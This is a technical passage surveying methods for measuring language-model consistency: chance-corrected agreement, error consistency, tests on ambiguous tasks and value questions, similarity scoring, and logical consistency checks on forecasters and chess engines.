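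This correction makes tests with different formats easier to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 44% agreement on the four-option test becomes 0.26, while the same 44% on a yes-or-no test would become −0.12, which is worse than guessing. Across all ten models, average agreement on the incomplete-reasoning test was 46%, or −0.08 after correction.

However, a baseline of 1/4 corrects for the question format but not for accuracy, because it is the agreement expected from a model that guesses among four options. If a model is 90% accurate, two independent answers match about 81% of the time. The corrected agreement is then 0.75 with a baseline of 1/4, which looks like strong consistency, but 0 with a baseline that accounts for accuracy.

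The ten yes-or-no tests have a similar problem. "Yes" always counts as agreement, so a model that says yes to everything gets a perfect score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

Their study also uses an answer key to select questions. They left out tests based on multiple-choice questions that the model had first answered incorrectly. This removed 13% of the cases that reached the check, and the removed cases probably include a model's stable false beliefs.

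Mancoridis and Hitzig handle accuracy separately when they compare consistency with medical mistakes. They took a list of mistakes that physicians had confirmed and recorded how often each model repeated them. Among models with the same accuracy on medical exam questions, the more consistent ones tended to repeat more of the mistakes. They estimate that a rise of 0.28 in corrected agreement goes with about 37% higher odds of a mistake. Within a single model, however, mistakes were not clearly more common on the medical concepts it handled more consistently. With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the result.

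### Correcting for accuracy

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann base the expected figure on accuracy in *Beyond accuracy*. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong should be:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)

They put this into the chance-correction formula and call the result error consistency. In one experiment with altered pictures, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.33, while a person and a standard image-recognition program averaged 0.07. The program's errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than chance would predict.

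A tester can apply the same measure to a single language model by treating two wordings of each question as two observers. Suppose a model is 60% accurate on each wording of 100 questions, with 50 questions right both times and 30 wrong both times. The observed agreement in correctness is 80% and the agreement expected by chance is 52%, so the error consistency is 0.58.

Goel and colleagues adapted the measure for language models and called it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It counts two wrong answers as agreeing only if they are the same, and it calculates expected agreement with the formula for independent answers in the previous section. CAPA can also use the probability that a model gives each option. If one model puts 49% on option A and 51% on B, and another does the reverse, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost identical.

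### When every answer is wrong

The previous section compared three models that each answer 100 four-option questions twice. Here are their scores under each correction, using only the options they chose:

| Model | Relative consistency | Corrected for format | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always right | 100% | 1 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| B: same wrong option both times | 100% | 1 | 0/0 | 1 |
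| C: random wrong option each time | 100% | about 0.11 | 0/0 | about 0 |

Relative consistency is 100% for any model with no right answers, because c can only be 0 and that value therefore has a probability of 1. Models B and C therefore get the same score as Model A. The problem can also affect models with a few right answers. A model that gets four of 200 questions right, all in different pairs, has a relative consistency of 97%.

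Error consistency is undefined for models that are always wrong. Two sets of answers that are all wrong count as agreeing on every question, and the agreement expected by chance is also 1, so the formula gives (1 − 1)/(1 − 1), or 0/0. It does not give the score of 1 that Goel and colleagues state for two such models. A model that gets one question in 100 right on each wording scores 1 if it is the same question both times and −0.01 if it is not. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann limit the measure to observers whose accuracy is neither perfect nor at the level of guessing.

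CAPA does separate Models B and C, because it compares their wrong answers. (With only two options there is just one wrong answer, so CAPA is undefined at zero accuracy too.) Its weakness is that, like the formula it uses, it assumes wrong answers are spread evenly across the options. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models and found that two models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as this assumption predicts.

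For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou use the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question match, rather than assuming a rate. This estimate is a fairer baseline for comparing different models, but it can hide a stable belief that many models share. Suppose a model answers Sydney nine times out of ten when asked for the capital of Australia. If the other models answer Sydney just as often, the model's agreement with itself will be no higher than the baseline, and its corrected score will be about 0.

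### Some questions are harder than others

Relative consistency, error consistency and CAPA all assume that a model is equally likely to be right on every question. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that this isn't true. Differences in difficulty make even unconnected answers agree more often, and these corrections count that extra agreement as consistency.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 easy questions and a 30% chance on each of 50 hard ones. It answers two wordings of each question, and its two answers are independent. Its overall accuracy is 60%.

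| | Typical result | Expected if all questions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 45 | 36 |
| Both answers wrong | 25 | 16 |
| One right, one wrong | 30 | 48 |

The model's relative consistency is over 99.9%, and its error consistency is 0.38, higher than the 0.33 that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found for pairs of people. Yet all of the agreement beyond chance comes from some questions being harder than others. That matters to someone who wants to know whether both answers come from a single underlying view, though perhaps not to someone who only wants dependable answers.

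One could try to remove the effect by sampling each question many times and using the model's own success rate on that question as the baseline. In the example, the extra agreement would disappear, as it should. But a model with a completely stable view of every question would have a success rate of 0 or 1 on each, so its expected agreement would be 100% and its corrected score would be 0/0, which is undefined. Estimating difficulty from other models avoids this problem, but a question that is hard for most models may be easy for the one being tested.

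It is uncertain how much differences in question difficulty affect these scores in real tests. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and checked whether difficulty could explain the trend. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major factor. But difficulty could still inflate every model's score without causing the trend. Tieman and Markou's baseline allows for some wrong options being more tempting than others, but it uses one error rate per model, and they note that differences in difficulty still affect the score.

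### Counting only wrong answers

The simplest alternative is to look only at questions the model got wrong both times and calculate how often the two wrong answers match. Right answers then can't inflate the score, so it needs no correction for accuracy. Model B gets 100% and Model C gets about 33%. The measure doesn't work for a model that is always right, because there are no wrong answers to compare.

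Researchers have mostly used it to compare different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models chose the same wrong option on 97% of the four-option questions that both got wrong. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was attractive.

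However, the model's own mistakes determine which questions count. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings. It gets 40 right both times, gives the same wrong answer to 10 both times, and gets the other 50 right in only one wording. Its agreement on wrong answers is 100%, although it changed its answer to half the questions. Tieman and Markou avoid this problem by counting every question on which at least one answer is wrong. This model would then score 10 out of 60, or 17%, before any correction for chance.

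The selection also makes it hard to compare models of different accuracy. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong in both wordings. Its wrong answers match a third of the time on 50 of them, and 90% of the time on the other 50, which have a very tempting wrong option. Its score is about 62%. If it then learns the right answers to the first 50, its score rises to 90%, even though it answers the rest as before. This could partly explain why *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong.

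An accurate model may also make too few mistakes to analyse. Tieman and Markou compared groups of five models on questions that all five got wrong, and required at least 30 usable questions for each group. On a test of grade-school mathematics, only 1,414 of 501,942 possible groups met this requirement, so they left that test out.

Finally, an answer counts as wrong when it differs from the answer key, and keys contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" option. For six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such faults are rare across the test but common where models agree almost unanimously on a "wrong" answer, so a tester should check the key for those questions before treating the answers as shared false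 beliefs.

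## Questions with several acceptable answers or no right answer

When a question has only one right answer, any two right answers match, so testers have to correct measures of agreement for accuracy. A model that knows the subject can still give different right answers to a question that has several equally good ones. If its answers agree anyway, something about the model other than its knowledge of the subject must make them agree.

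For example, the sequence 2, 4 continues with 6 if the rule is 2x, and with 8 if the rule is 2 to the power x. Suppose a tester asks a model for the next number and, in a separate conversation, for the rule:

| Next number | Rule | Is each answer acceptable? | Do they fit together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2x | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 2ˣ | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 2ˣ | Yes | No |
| 8 | 2x | Yes | No |

A model that picks one of the two rules at random each time is 100% accurate, but its answers are consistent with each other only half the time.

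Many other questions have no single right answer, or none that a tester could look up. They include questions of value, questions about future events, and questions about the object a model claims to have in mind in a guessing game.

### The integer-sequence experiment

In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) built a test from sequences like 2, 4. They searched eight families of functions for pairs that produce the same numbers at first and then diverge. Some of the resulting sequences are much less obviously ambiguous than 2, 4. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under the rule 4x + 3, but with another 15 under a rule that combines the binary digits of 3x and 3.

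They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. The prompts listed the permitted types of function and included some worked examples. Each model gave the next number in one conversation and the rule, as a line of computer code, in another, both at temperature 0. A pair of answers counted as consistent if the rule produced the given numbers followed by the model's next number.

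| Model | Exact rule, unambiguous sequences | Right next number, unambiguous sequences | Consistency, ambiguous sequences | Expected from independent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 31% | 66% | 67% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 78% | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 79% | 82% | 15% |

The last column estimates how consistent each model would be if it were as accurate as the first two columns show but chose its valid answers at random. All three models were far more consistent than that.

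The real gap is probably smaller, because this baseline is low. It is based on accuracy on unambiguous sequences, where only one rule counts as right. In later runs, GPT-4 gave a valid rule for 72% of ambiguous sequences with four numbers and 91% of those with two. A model that always picks at random between two valid answers would be consistent 50% of the time, not 15%.

The baseline also assumes that all valid answers are equally attractive. If a model chooses valid answer i with probability qᵢ, two independent choices match with probability:

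Σᵢ qᵢ²

A model that chooses 2x over 2ˣ nine times out of ten would score 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, the same as GPT-4. At temperature 0, even a slight preference for simple rules could lead to the same choice in both conversations. The consistency would be real, but it would come from a general habit rather than an assessment of each sequence.

Bartsch and colleagues also varied the instructions, telling the models to make their two answers match, to give the most likely answer, or to choose at random among the valid ones. The share of consistent pairs hardly changed, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a particular prompt. The models also judged their own consistency poorly. When given their own rule and next number together, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to classify the two as matching when they didn't. GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three but underestimated its own consistency.

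Finally, Bartsch and colleagues tested whether a model also assigns high probability to valid answers that it does not give. They could test only text-davinci-003, because no other model let them see the probabilities of its most likely tokens. It almost always gave the other valid continuations a higher probability than any wrong number. For rules, which they presented as multiple-choice options, the equivalent rate was at most about 30%. They concluded that even a consistent model computes several possible answers internally, and that ordinary sampling might produce any of them.

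But their test compares only the order of the probabilities, so the valid alternatives could still be very unlikely. The median log probability was about −13.8 for valid answers the model didn't choose and −20.7 for wrong ones. If these are natural logarithms, as in OpenAI's interface, they correspond to probabilities of about one in a million and one in a billion. So although the model distinguished valid alternatives from wrong answers, sampling would almost never produce a typical valid alternative.

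### Why ability still matters

A model can only be consistent on this test if it finds a valid rule, so ability still affects the score. Bartsch and colleagues made the task harder by writing the numbers in binary, and their results show how much of the drop came from a loss of ability:

| Model and task | Valid rule | Consistent pair | Consistent, if the rule was valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, four decimal numbers | 72% | 72% | 97% |
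| GPT-4, two decimal numbers | 91% | 88% | 97% |
| GPT-4, four binary numbers | 27% | 25% | 85% |
| GPT-4, two binary numbers | 34% | 19% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, two decimal numbers | 54% | 40% | 70% |

GPT-4's consistency on sequences of four numbers fell from 72% to 25% when the notation changed, mostly because it found a valid rule less often. When it did find one, its next number still fit the rule 85% of the time. With two binary numbers, however, its answers often didn't fit the rule even when the rule was valid.

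Like all-correct consistency, this scoring can count answers as inconsistent when they are wrong but agree with each other. Suppose a model wrongly gives 3x as the rule for the sequence 2, 4, and gives 9 as the next number because 3 × 3 is 9. Both answers follow from the same mistake, but the test counts them as inconsistent because 3x doesn't produce 2, 4. The last column of the table leaves invalid rules out of the score, but it does so by ignoring such cases.

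Limited ability can also make a model look more consistent. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the number of correct answers a question has from the number a model can produce. A model that has not learned powers of 2 will have only one way to continue 2, 4, so its answers will agree. A more knowledgeable model might score lower on consistency.

A tester could try to use only questions for which the model knows at least two answers, but this is difficult to check by asking the model. When Bartsch and colleagues had models list every valid answer they could find, the models rarely included wrong ones, but even the best results covered only 41% of the valid next numbers and 49% of the valid rules.

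### Newer tests with ambiguous tasks

More recent experiments use tasks that people actually give to language models. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B write programs from descriptions that could be read in more than one way. For example, one program had to find the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and pieces of text, which could mean the largest whole number or the largest number of any kind.

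Researchers sampled ten programs for each description at temperature 0.8 and ran them on the same inputs. They treated two programs as the same if their outputs always matched, even if their code differed. For simple Python tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, all ten programs behaved identically in 50% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the type of description. The models often produced code for one reading of the description without indicating that there were others.

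Ten matching programs don't prove that a model has only one reading, though. If it produces another reading with probability ε, the chance of missing that reading in k samples is (1−ε)ᵏ. Ten samples would miss a reading with a 26% probability about 5% of the time. When Richter and Papadakis took 25 samples, the share of ambiguous tasks on which Qwen3-32B produced only one reading fell from 73% to 24%. They calculate that about 300 samples are needed to be 95% confident of missing no more than 1% of a model's output.

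*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) introduces Orchid, a larger test of this kind with 1,304 programming tasks and four types of ambiguity. It likewise compares what the programs do.

A model can also interpret the same prompt differently after its developer updates it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) used 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and left some of them out of the prompts. Models often met the missing requirements anyway, but inconsistently, and an update was more likely to make them worse at meeting these requirements than at meeting those stated in the prompt.

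When a model's answers to an ambiguous question vary, the cause may be the question rather than the model. In *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026) give the example "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", which could refer to patients' age now or at diagnosis. They write out the possible readings and then collect several answers to each. They measure ambiguity by the differences between the readings and instability by the differences among answers to the same reading.

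They tried this with five models on two sets of 300 questions, for which other researchers had already written out the readings. Among questions with varied answers overall, accuracy on one set was 57% when instability was low and 21% when it was high. On the other set, it was 47% and 13%. This suggests that the method separates reasonable variation from unreliable answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the instability score predicted failures little better than chance.

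### Questions of value

Questions of value have no agreed answers, but people still expect someone who supports women's rights in one answer to support them in the next. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested models on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. They compared answers across paraphrases of a question, across different questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

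For each multiple-choice question, they recorded the probability the model gave to supporting or opposing the topic, then measured how far these probabilities lay from a common centre. A score of 0 means the probabilities were always the same, and the maximum with two options is about 0.46. They also gave questions on controversial American topics to people, 84 of whom answered several questions about one topic.

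| Inconsistency within a topic | Mean | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3, trained for chat | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, before chat training | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The large models were about as consistent as people, or more so. Like people, Llama 3 was very consistent on women's rights and very inconsistent on euthanasia. Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. Chat training generally made models less consistent within a topic.

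The comparison with people is not quite fair, however, because Moore and colleagues recorded each person's answer as entirely for or entirely against. Someone who moved from slight support to slight opposition counted as having completely reversed their view, while a model that moved from 60% support to 40% would get a much lower inconsistency score. A model that gave 50% to each option on every question would get a perfect 0 despite favoring neither option. The low scores of models before chat training may therefore partly reflect indecision.

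*VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model applies a stated principle the same way when it writes and when it judges. It uses 158 principles on matters such as physical safety and national harmony. For each principle, a model wrote about 100 short exchanges, some meant to comply with it and some meant to violate it. The same model then judged each exchange in a fresh conversation. The table shows four of the 24 models, all prompted in Chinese.

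| Model | Share of violating cases | Agreement | Agreement with both types weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9% | 93.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 10% | 90.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | 39% | 71.0% | 63.0% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct seems consistent at 90%, but it had few violating cases. A judge that labeled every case compliant would score 50% in the last column, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored barely higher. Mancoridis and Hitzig's yes-or-no tests have the same weakness.

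Low agreement can reflect a lack of writing ability rather than a change in the model's values between writing and judging. Wu, Zheng and colleagues audited 200 disagreements and attributed 82% to the model failing to write the type of case it was supposed to, and only 15% to a reversed judgement. If a model tries to write a violation but fails, it may be applying the principle correctly when it later judges the result compliant.

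### Contradiction or fair distinction?

Two answers contradict each other only if no single position allows both. Moore and colleagues point out that someone might oppose euthanasia morally but not legally. That person would say that euthanasia is unacceptable but should be legal, and the researchers' topic measure would count those answers as inconsistent. Controversial topics may invite more such distinctions, so a high inconsistency score for euthanasia doesn't by itself show that a model has confused views.

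A model that says euthanasia is wrong but should be legal may be inconsistent, or it may be distinguishing morality from law. Rewording each question separately can help to tell which. If both answers stay the same every time, the model has probably drawn a stable distinction. If its answer to the moral question changes with the wording, the difference between morality and law doesn't explain the change. A tester could then ask about a similar case, such as adultery, to see whether the model applies the same distinction there.

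Some changes in a situation are good reasons to change an answer. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. They then made the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. For each change, they measured the shift in the probability of breaking the rule:

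shift = p(break rule | changed dilemma) − p(break rule | original dilemma)

The researchers asked about each dilemma 60 times, using three question formats and both orders of the options, to keep incidental wording from affecting the result. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Shifts of this size often leave a model's most common answer unchanged.

People's answers shifted in the same direction in a survey with 132 participants and 20 dilemmas. The shift was largest, at 12 points, when someone close was involved, while most of the models responded most strongly to explicit benefits. Each participant saw only one version of a dilemma, so the survey measures differences between groups, not whether one person would be consistent. But many people evidently treat these details as relevant, so a model's answers don't contradict each other if they vary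 with the same details. A consistency score can't settle the moral question of whether family ties should matter.

Other changes are plainly irrelevant. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five fairly small models choose "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." Nothing indicates the mechanic's gender, so either pronoun is acceptable. The researchers then added a preceding sentence that gave the customer's gender, which has no bearing on the mechanic's.

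The customer's gender strongly affected the pronoun that the models chose for the mechanic, usually shifting the choice towards the same gender. Without the extra sentence, four of the five models tended to follow gender stereotypes about the person's role, but with it this tendency mostly disappeared. A tester who used only the plain sentences would therefore have measured a bias that doesn't persist in slightly longer texts. In 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, no combination of a fixed tendency and a simple habit of repeating pronouns could explain the change. This share also depended on the order of the options. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, it was more than a quarter in one order and only 3% in the other.

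A change to a question is harder to classify when it only draws attention to something already there. In another experiment, *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* gave models everyday dilemmas and then repeated them with the values behind each option named. Naming a value adds no new facts, so a changed decision is harder to justify than one prompted by a new detail. But a person might also reconsider after seeing that a choice is between loyalty and honesty. Larger models and models with more training to follow human preferences generally kept their decisions more often.

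Consistency isn't always desirable. Moore and colleagues mention simulations of a population, in which a model should give the range of answers that different people would.

### Deciding whether two answers say the same thing

Without an answer key, a tester compares a model's answers with one another. This is easy for numbers or multiple-choice options, but two paragraphs can differ in almost every word and still give the same advice. Someone has to decide what counts as the same answer, and the number of comparisons grows quickly: ten answers make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. The main methods fail in different ways:

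| Method | What it compares | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Shared words and phrases | "Sydney is the capital" and "Sydney is not the capital" look very similar |
| Embedding similarity | Numerical representations of meaning | Texts on one topic can look similar even when they disagree |
| Entailment | Whether each text follows from the other | One extra detail can make two answers count as different |
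| Language-model judge | Whatever the judge's instructions specify | The judge makes mistakes of its own |
| Human judgement | Readers' views of the meaning | Ratings are expensive, and readers disagree |

Several of the studies above use a language model as the judge. Moore and colleagues used Llama 3 to classify open-ended answers as supporting or opposing a topic, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of two other models. Such labels make long answers easy to compare but leave out the reasons in them. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi define sameness by the task. For questions about patient records, they use the judge to check whether two readings of a question would lead to equivalent database queries.

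If two programs must give the same outputs, a tester can compare them by running them, without interpreting any text, as Richter and Papadakis did. The result still depends on the test inputs. Inputs written by a language model usually revealed slightly fewer differences between programs than the original inputs did.

### Comparing automatic measures with human ratings

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, checked how well automatic measures match human judgement. They used 50 questions about short stories and 50 prompts from real chatbot users. Three fairly small models, from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, shared the 100 prompts and gave ten answers to each. Next, 2,976 people each rated the similarity of five pairs of answers on a six-point scale. For each pair, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest.

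They compared the ratings with two measures of word overlap, BLEU and ROUGE, and two that use embeddings, BERTScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder. An embedding represents a text, or part of one, as a list of numbers, so a program can calculate how similar two texts are. The table gives the range of rank correlations for these four measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure put the pairs in the same order as people did.

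| Model | Questions about stories | Real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.82 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Llama | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Mistral | 0.53 to 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.57 |

Over all prompts, the correlations ranged from 0.71 for BERTScore to 0.75 for the Universal Sentence Encoder. The two word-overlap measures did almost as well as the encoder, at 0.73 and 0.74, perhaps because a model that repeats an answer also tends to repeat its wording. All four measures did worse on real users' prompts, whose answers were about two to three times as long. This is a problem for testers because they need such measures most for open-ended answers.

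Wu, Lin and colleagues also scored each answer by its average similarity to the other nine. When they measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with scores based on people's ratings. A measure that groups answers by entailment had a lower correlation. A combination of 16 scores based on the model's token probabilities did about as well as the encoder. It's fast because it doesn't compare the answers with one another. But the researchers had to fit it to human ratings first, and many companies don't reveal the probabilities it needs.

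Human ratings have limits too. The researchers report moderate agreement among the raters (0.72, where 1 is perfect), but they calculated it after removing the highest and lowest ratings, which makes agreement look higher. General similarity may also be the wrong standard for a particular use. "Take one tablet" and "take two tablets" are similar sentences, but the difference matters to a patient. A correlation shows only whether a measure puts pairs in the right order, so to calculate an agreement rate, a tester still has to choose the score above which two answers count as the same.

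### A similarity score in a crisis simulation

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had to choose such a cut-off. They had five models from OpenAI and Anthropic advise the American president in an imaginary conflict with China over Taiwan, and collected 20 free-form answers to each prompt at temperature 1.

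They first tried entailment. Two answers went into the same group if each followed from the other, and the inconsistency score for n answers was:

Σᵢ (n − |Cᵢ|) / (n² − n)

Here |Cᵢ| is the size of the group that contains answer i. The formula gives the share of pairs that fall in different groups, which is 1 minus the agreement rate. But almost every answer contained some detail that the others lacked, so nearly all the pairs counted as different, and the scores were too high to distinguish one model from another. Requiring entailment in only one direction, with no contradiction, didn't help, because in most pairs neither text entailed or contradicted the other.

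They therefore used BERTScore, which matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and combines these similarities. Their inconsistency score is 1 minus BERTScore. To check it, they had GPT-4o mini answer factual questions and then alter its answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging the text gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. Based on these results, they took a score of at least 0.25 to indicate some difference in meaning.

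All five models scored above 0.25 in the simulation, and OpenAI's models did so even at a temperature of 0.2. Rewording the prompt at temperature 0 also produced higher scores than the researchers would expect for answers with the same meaning.

The check doesn't fully support the cut-off, though. Each altered answer was an edited copy of the original, so it kept much of the original's wording or structure. Two answers that a model writes separately can differ in both, even when they recommend the same thing. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't measure how high such pairs score, and some might well exceed 0.25. But they read some of the answers and found the recommendations often had little in common, which is better evidence of inconsistency than the cut-off alone.

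A higher score also doesn't mean a stronger contradiction. In one altered pair, the original answer says that Americans have been working longer hours and the new one says shorter hours. Changes of meaning like this averaged 0.37. But two pieces of advice from GPT-4 scored 0.73, although both recommend talks through the United Nations and stronger defences for the same naval force. They differ on other steps, such as withdrawing a damaged ship or setting up a hotline. A president could follow most of both, so the score shows that the advice varied but not that GPT-4 contradicted itself.

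The form of the answer can change which models look most consistent. GPT-4 was the least consistent of the five models when they wrote free-form advice, but among the most consistent when they ranked 19 fixed options, from a diplomatic visit to a full nuclear attack.

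## Logical checks between answers whose truth is unknown

Suppose that, before the 2026 football World Cup, a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so the second probability should have been at least as high as the first. At least one of the forecasts was therefore wrong, and we could tell this before knowing any results.

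Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this reasoning into a general method. They had in mind models that outperform people at a task, for which people can't write a reliable answer key. Each check is a rule with two halves:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

If the questions x satisfy relation P, their true answers y must satisfy relation Q. In the example, P holds because winning requires surviving the group stage, and Q requires that the probability of winning be no higher than that of surviving it. The tester knows only that the true answers satisfy Q, but if the model's answers don't, at least one of them is wrong. The check doesn't show whether the model overrated Argentina's chance of winning, underrated its chance of surviving the group stage, or both.

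A model whose answers are all true passes every valid check, but so does a model whose false answers are consistent with each other. Failing a check is therefore much stronger evidence of error than passing one is of truth.

### Four checks on forecasts

Fluri and colleagues wrote 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 versions in all, and gave each kind of check a score from 0 (no violation) to 1:

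- Negation (175 pairs): the probabilities that something happens and that it doesn't should add up to 1. The score is |Pr(A) + Pr(not A) − 1|.
- Paraphrase (104 questions, each with three rewordings): every version should get the same probability. The score is the largest difference between any two versions.
- Monotonicity (50 questions, each about five different years): some quantities can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest. The score is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the order they should follow.
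- Bayes' rule (51 sets of four questions): Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) should equal Pr(B given A) × Pr(A). The score is the square root of the difference between the two products.

They called a violation strong if its score was above 0.2. These were the results in 2023 for two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
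| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the first three checks but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that more complex checks could still reveal errors in much stronger models.

The rows aren't directly comparable, though, because the square root makes the Bayes score far stricter. Suppose a model gives 50% to A, to B and to B given A, but 60% to A given B. The products are 0.30 and 0.25, and the square root of their difference is 0.22, which counts as strong. The same error of ten percentage points on a negation pair scores only 0.10. So some of the gap between 10.9% and 58.8% comes from the scoring.

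Randomness explains little of the inconsistency. When the researchers asked the same question four times in identical words instead of paraphrasing it, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations.

They also tried to make the models more consistent by changing the prompt. One prompt told the model to write out the opposite question first and then answer both together. GPT-4's strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and its Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. The last two changes amount to about five questions each, so they may be due to chance. Even so, the improvement on negation showed no sign of carrying over to the other checks. This matters because testers can check only a limited number of rules, and they would like success on those to mean that the model's forecasts are consistent in general.

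### Chess engines and bail decisions

Chess engines already play far better than any person, so Fluri and colleagues used them to test whether very strong systems are still inconsistent. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing about the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 randomly generated positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09% (about 180).

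Another check used 400,000 positions from a database of real games. An engine's rating of a position should barely change after it plays the move it recommends. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of its winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after the recommended move, because that move let the opponent force checkmate. Stockfish, an engine with a different design, also failed each kind of check in some positions.

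Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before rating one reduced failures by a factor of only three to seven. A program that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A low failure rate on randomly chosen questions can therefore hide serious errors, even in a system that almost always wins.

The method also works where people disagree about the right answer. People may disagree about who should get bail, but a longer criminal record shouldn't help a suspect get it. The researchers took the records of 1,560 suspects, made each one better or worse in ten ways, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The test checks only whether decisions are consistent, so a model that denied bail to everyone would have passed.

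In a second legal experiment, a smaller model predicted whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed only predictions that were already close to 50%, but rewording the fact that the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate scores with a single measure for every rule, the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the forecaster. The paper's example is a forecaster that gave both the Democratic and the Republican party a 60% chance of winning the 2024 American presidential election.

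Each probability can serve as the price of a contract that pays $1 if that party wins. A trader sells the forecaster one contract on each party and collects $1.20. At most one party can win, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents. A set of bets that makes money whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

If the forecaster never changed its prices, the trader could repeat the sale forever, so the profit needs a limit. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster that adjusts its prices as people trade. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1−p′)/(1−p)) if it doesn't. Here the trader's best strategy is to move both prices from 0.6 to 0.5:

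| Winner | Profit on Democratic contract | Profit on Republican contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | −$0.18 | $0.22 | $0.04 |
| Republican | $0.22 | −$0.18 | $0.04 |
| Neither | $0.22 | $0.22 | $0.45 |

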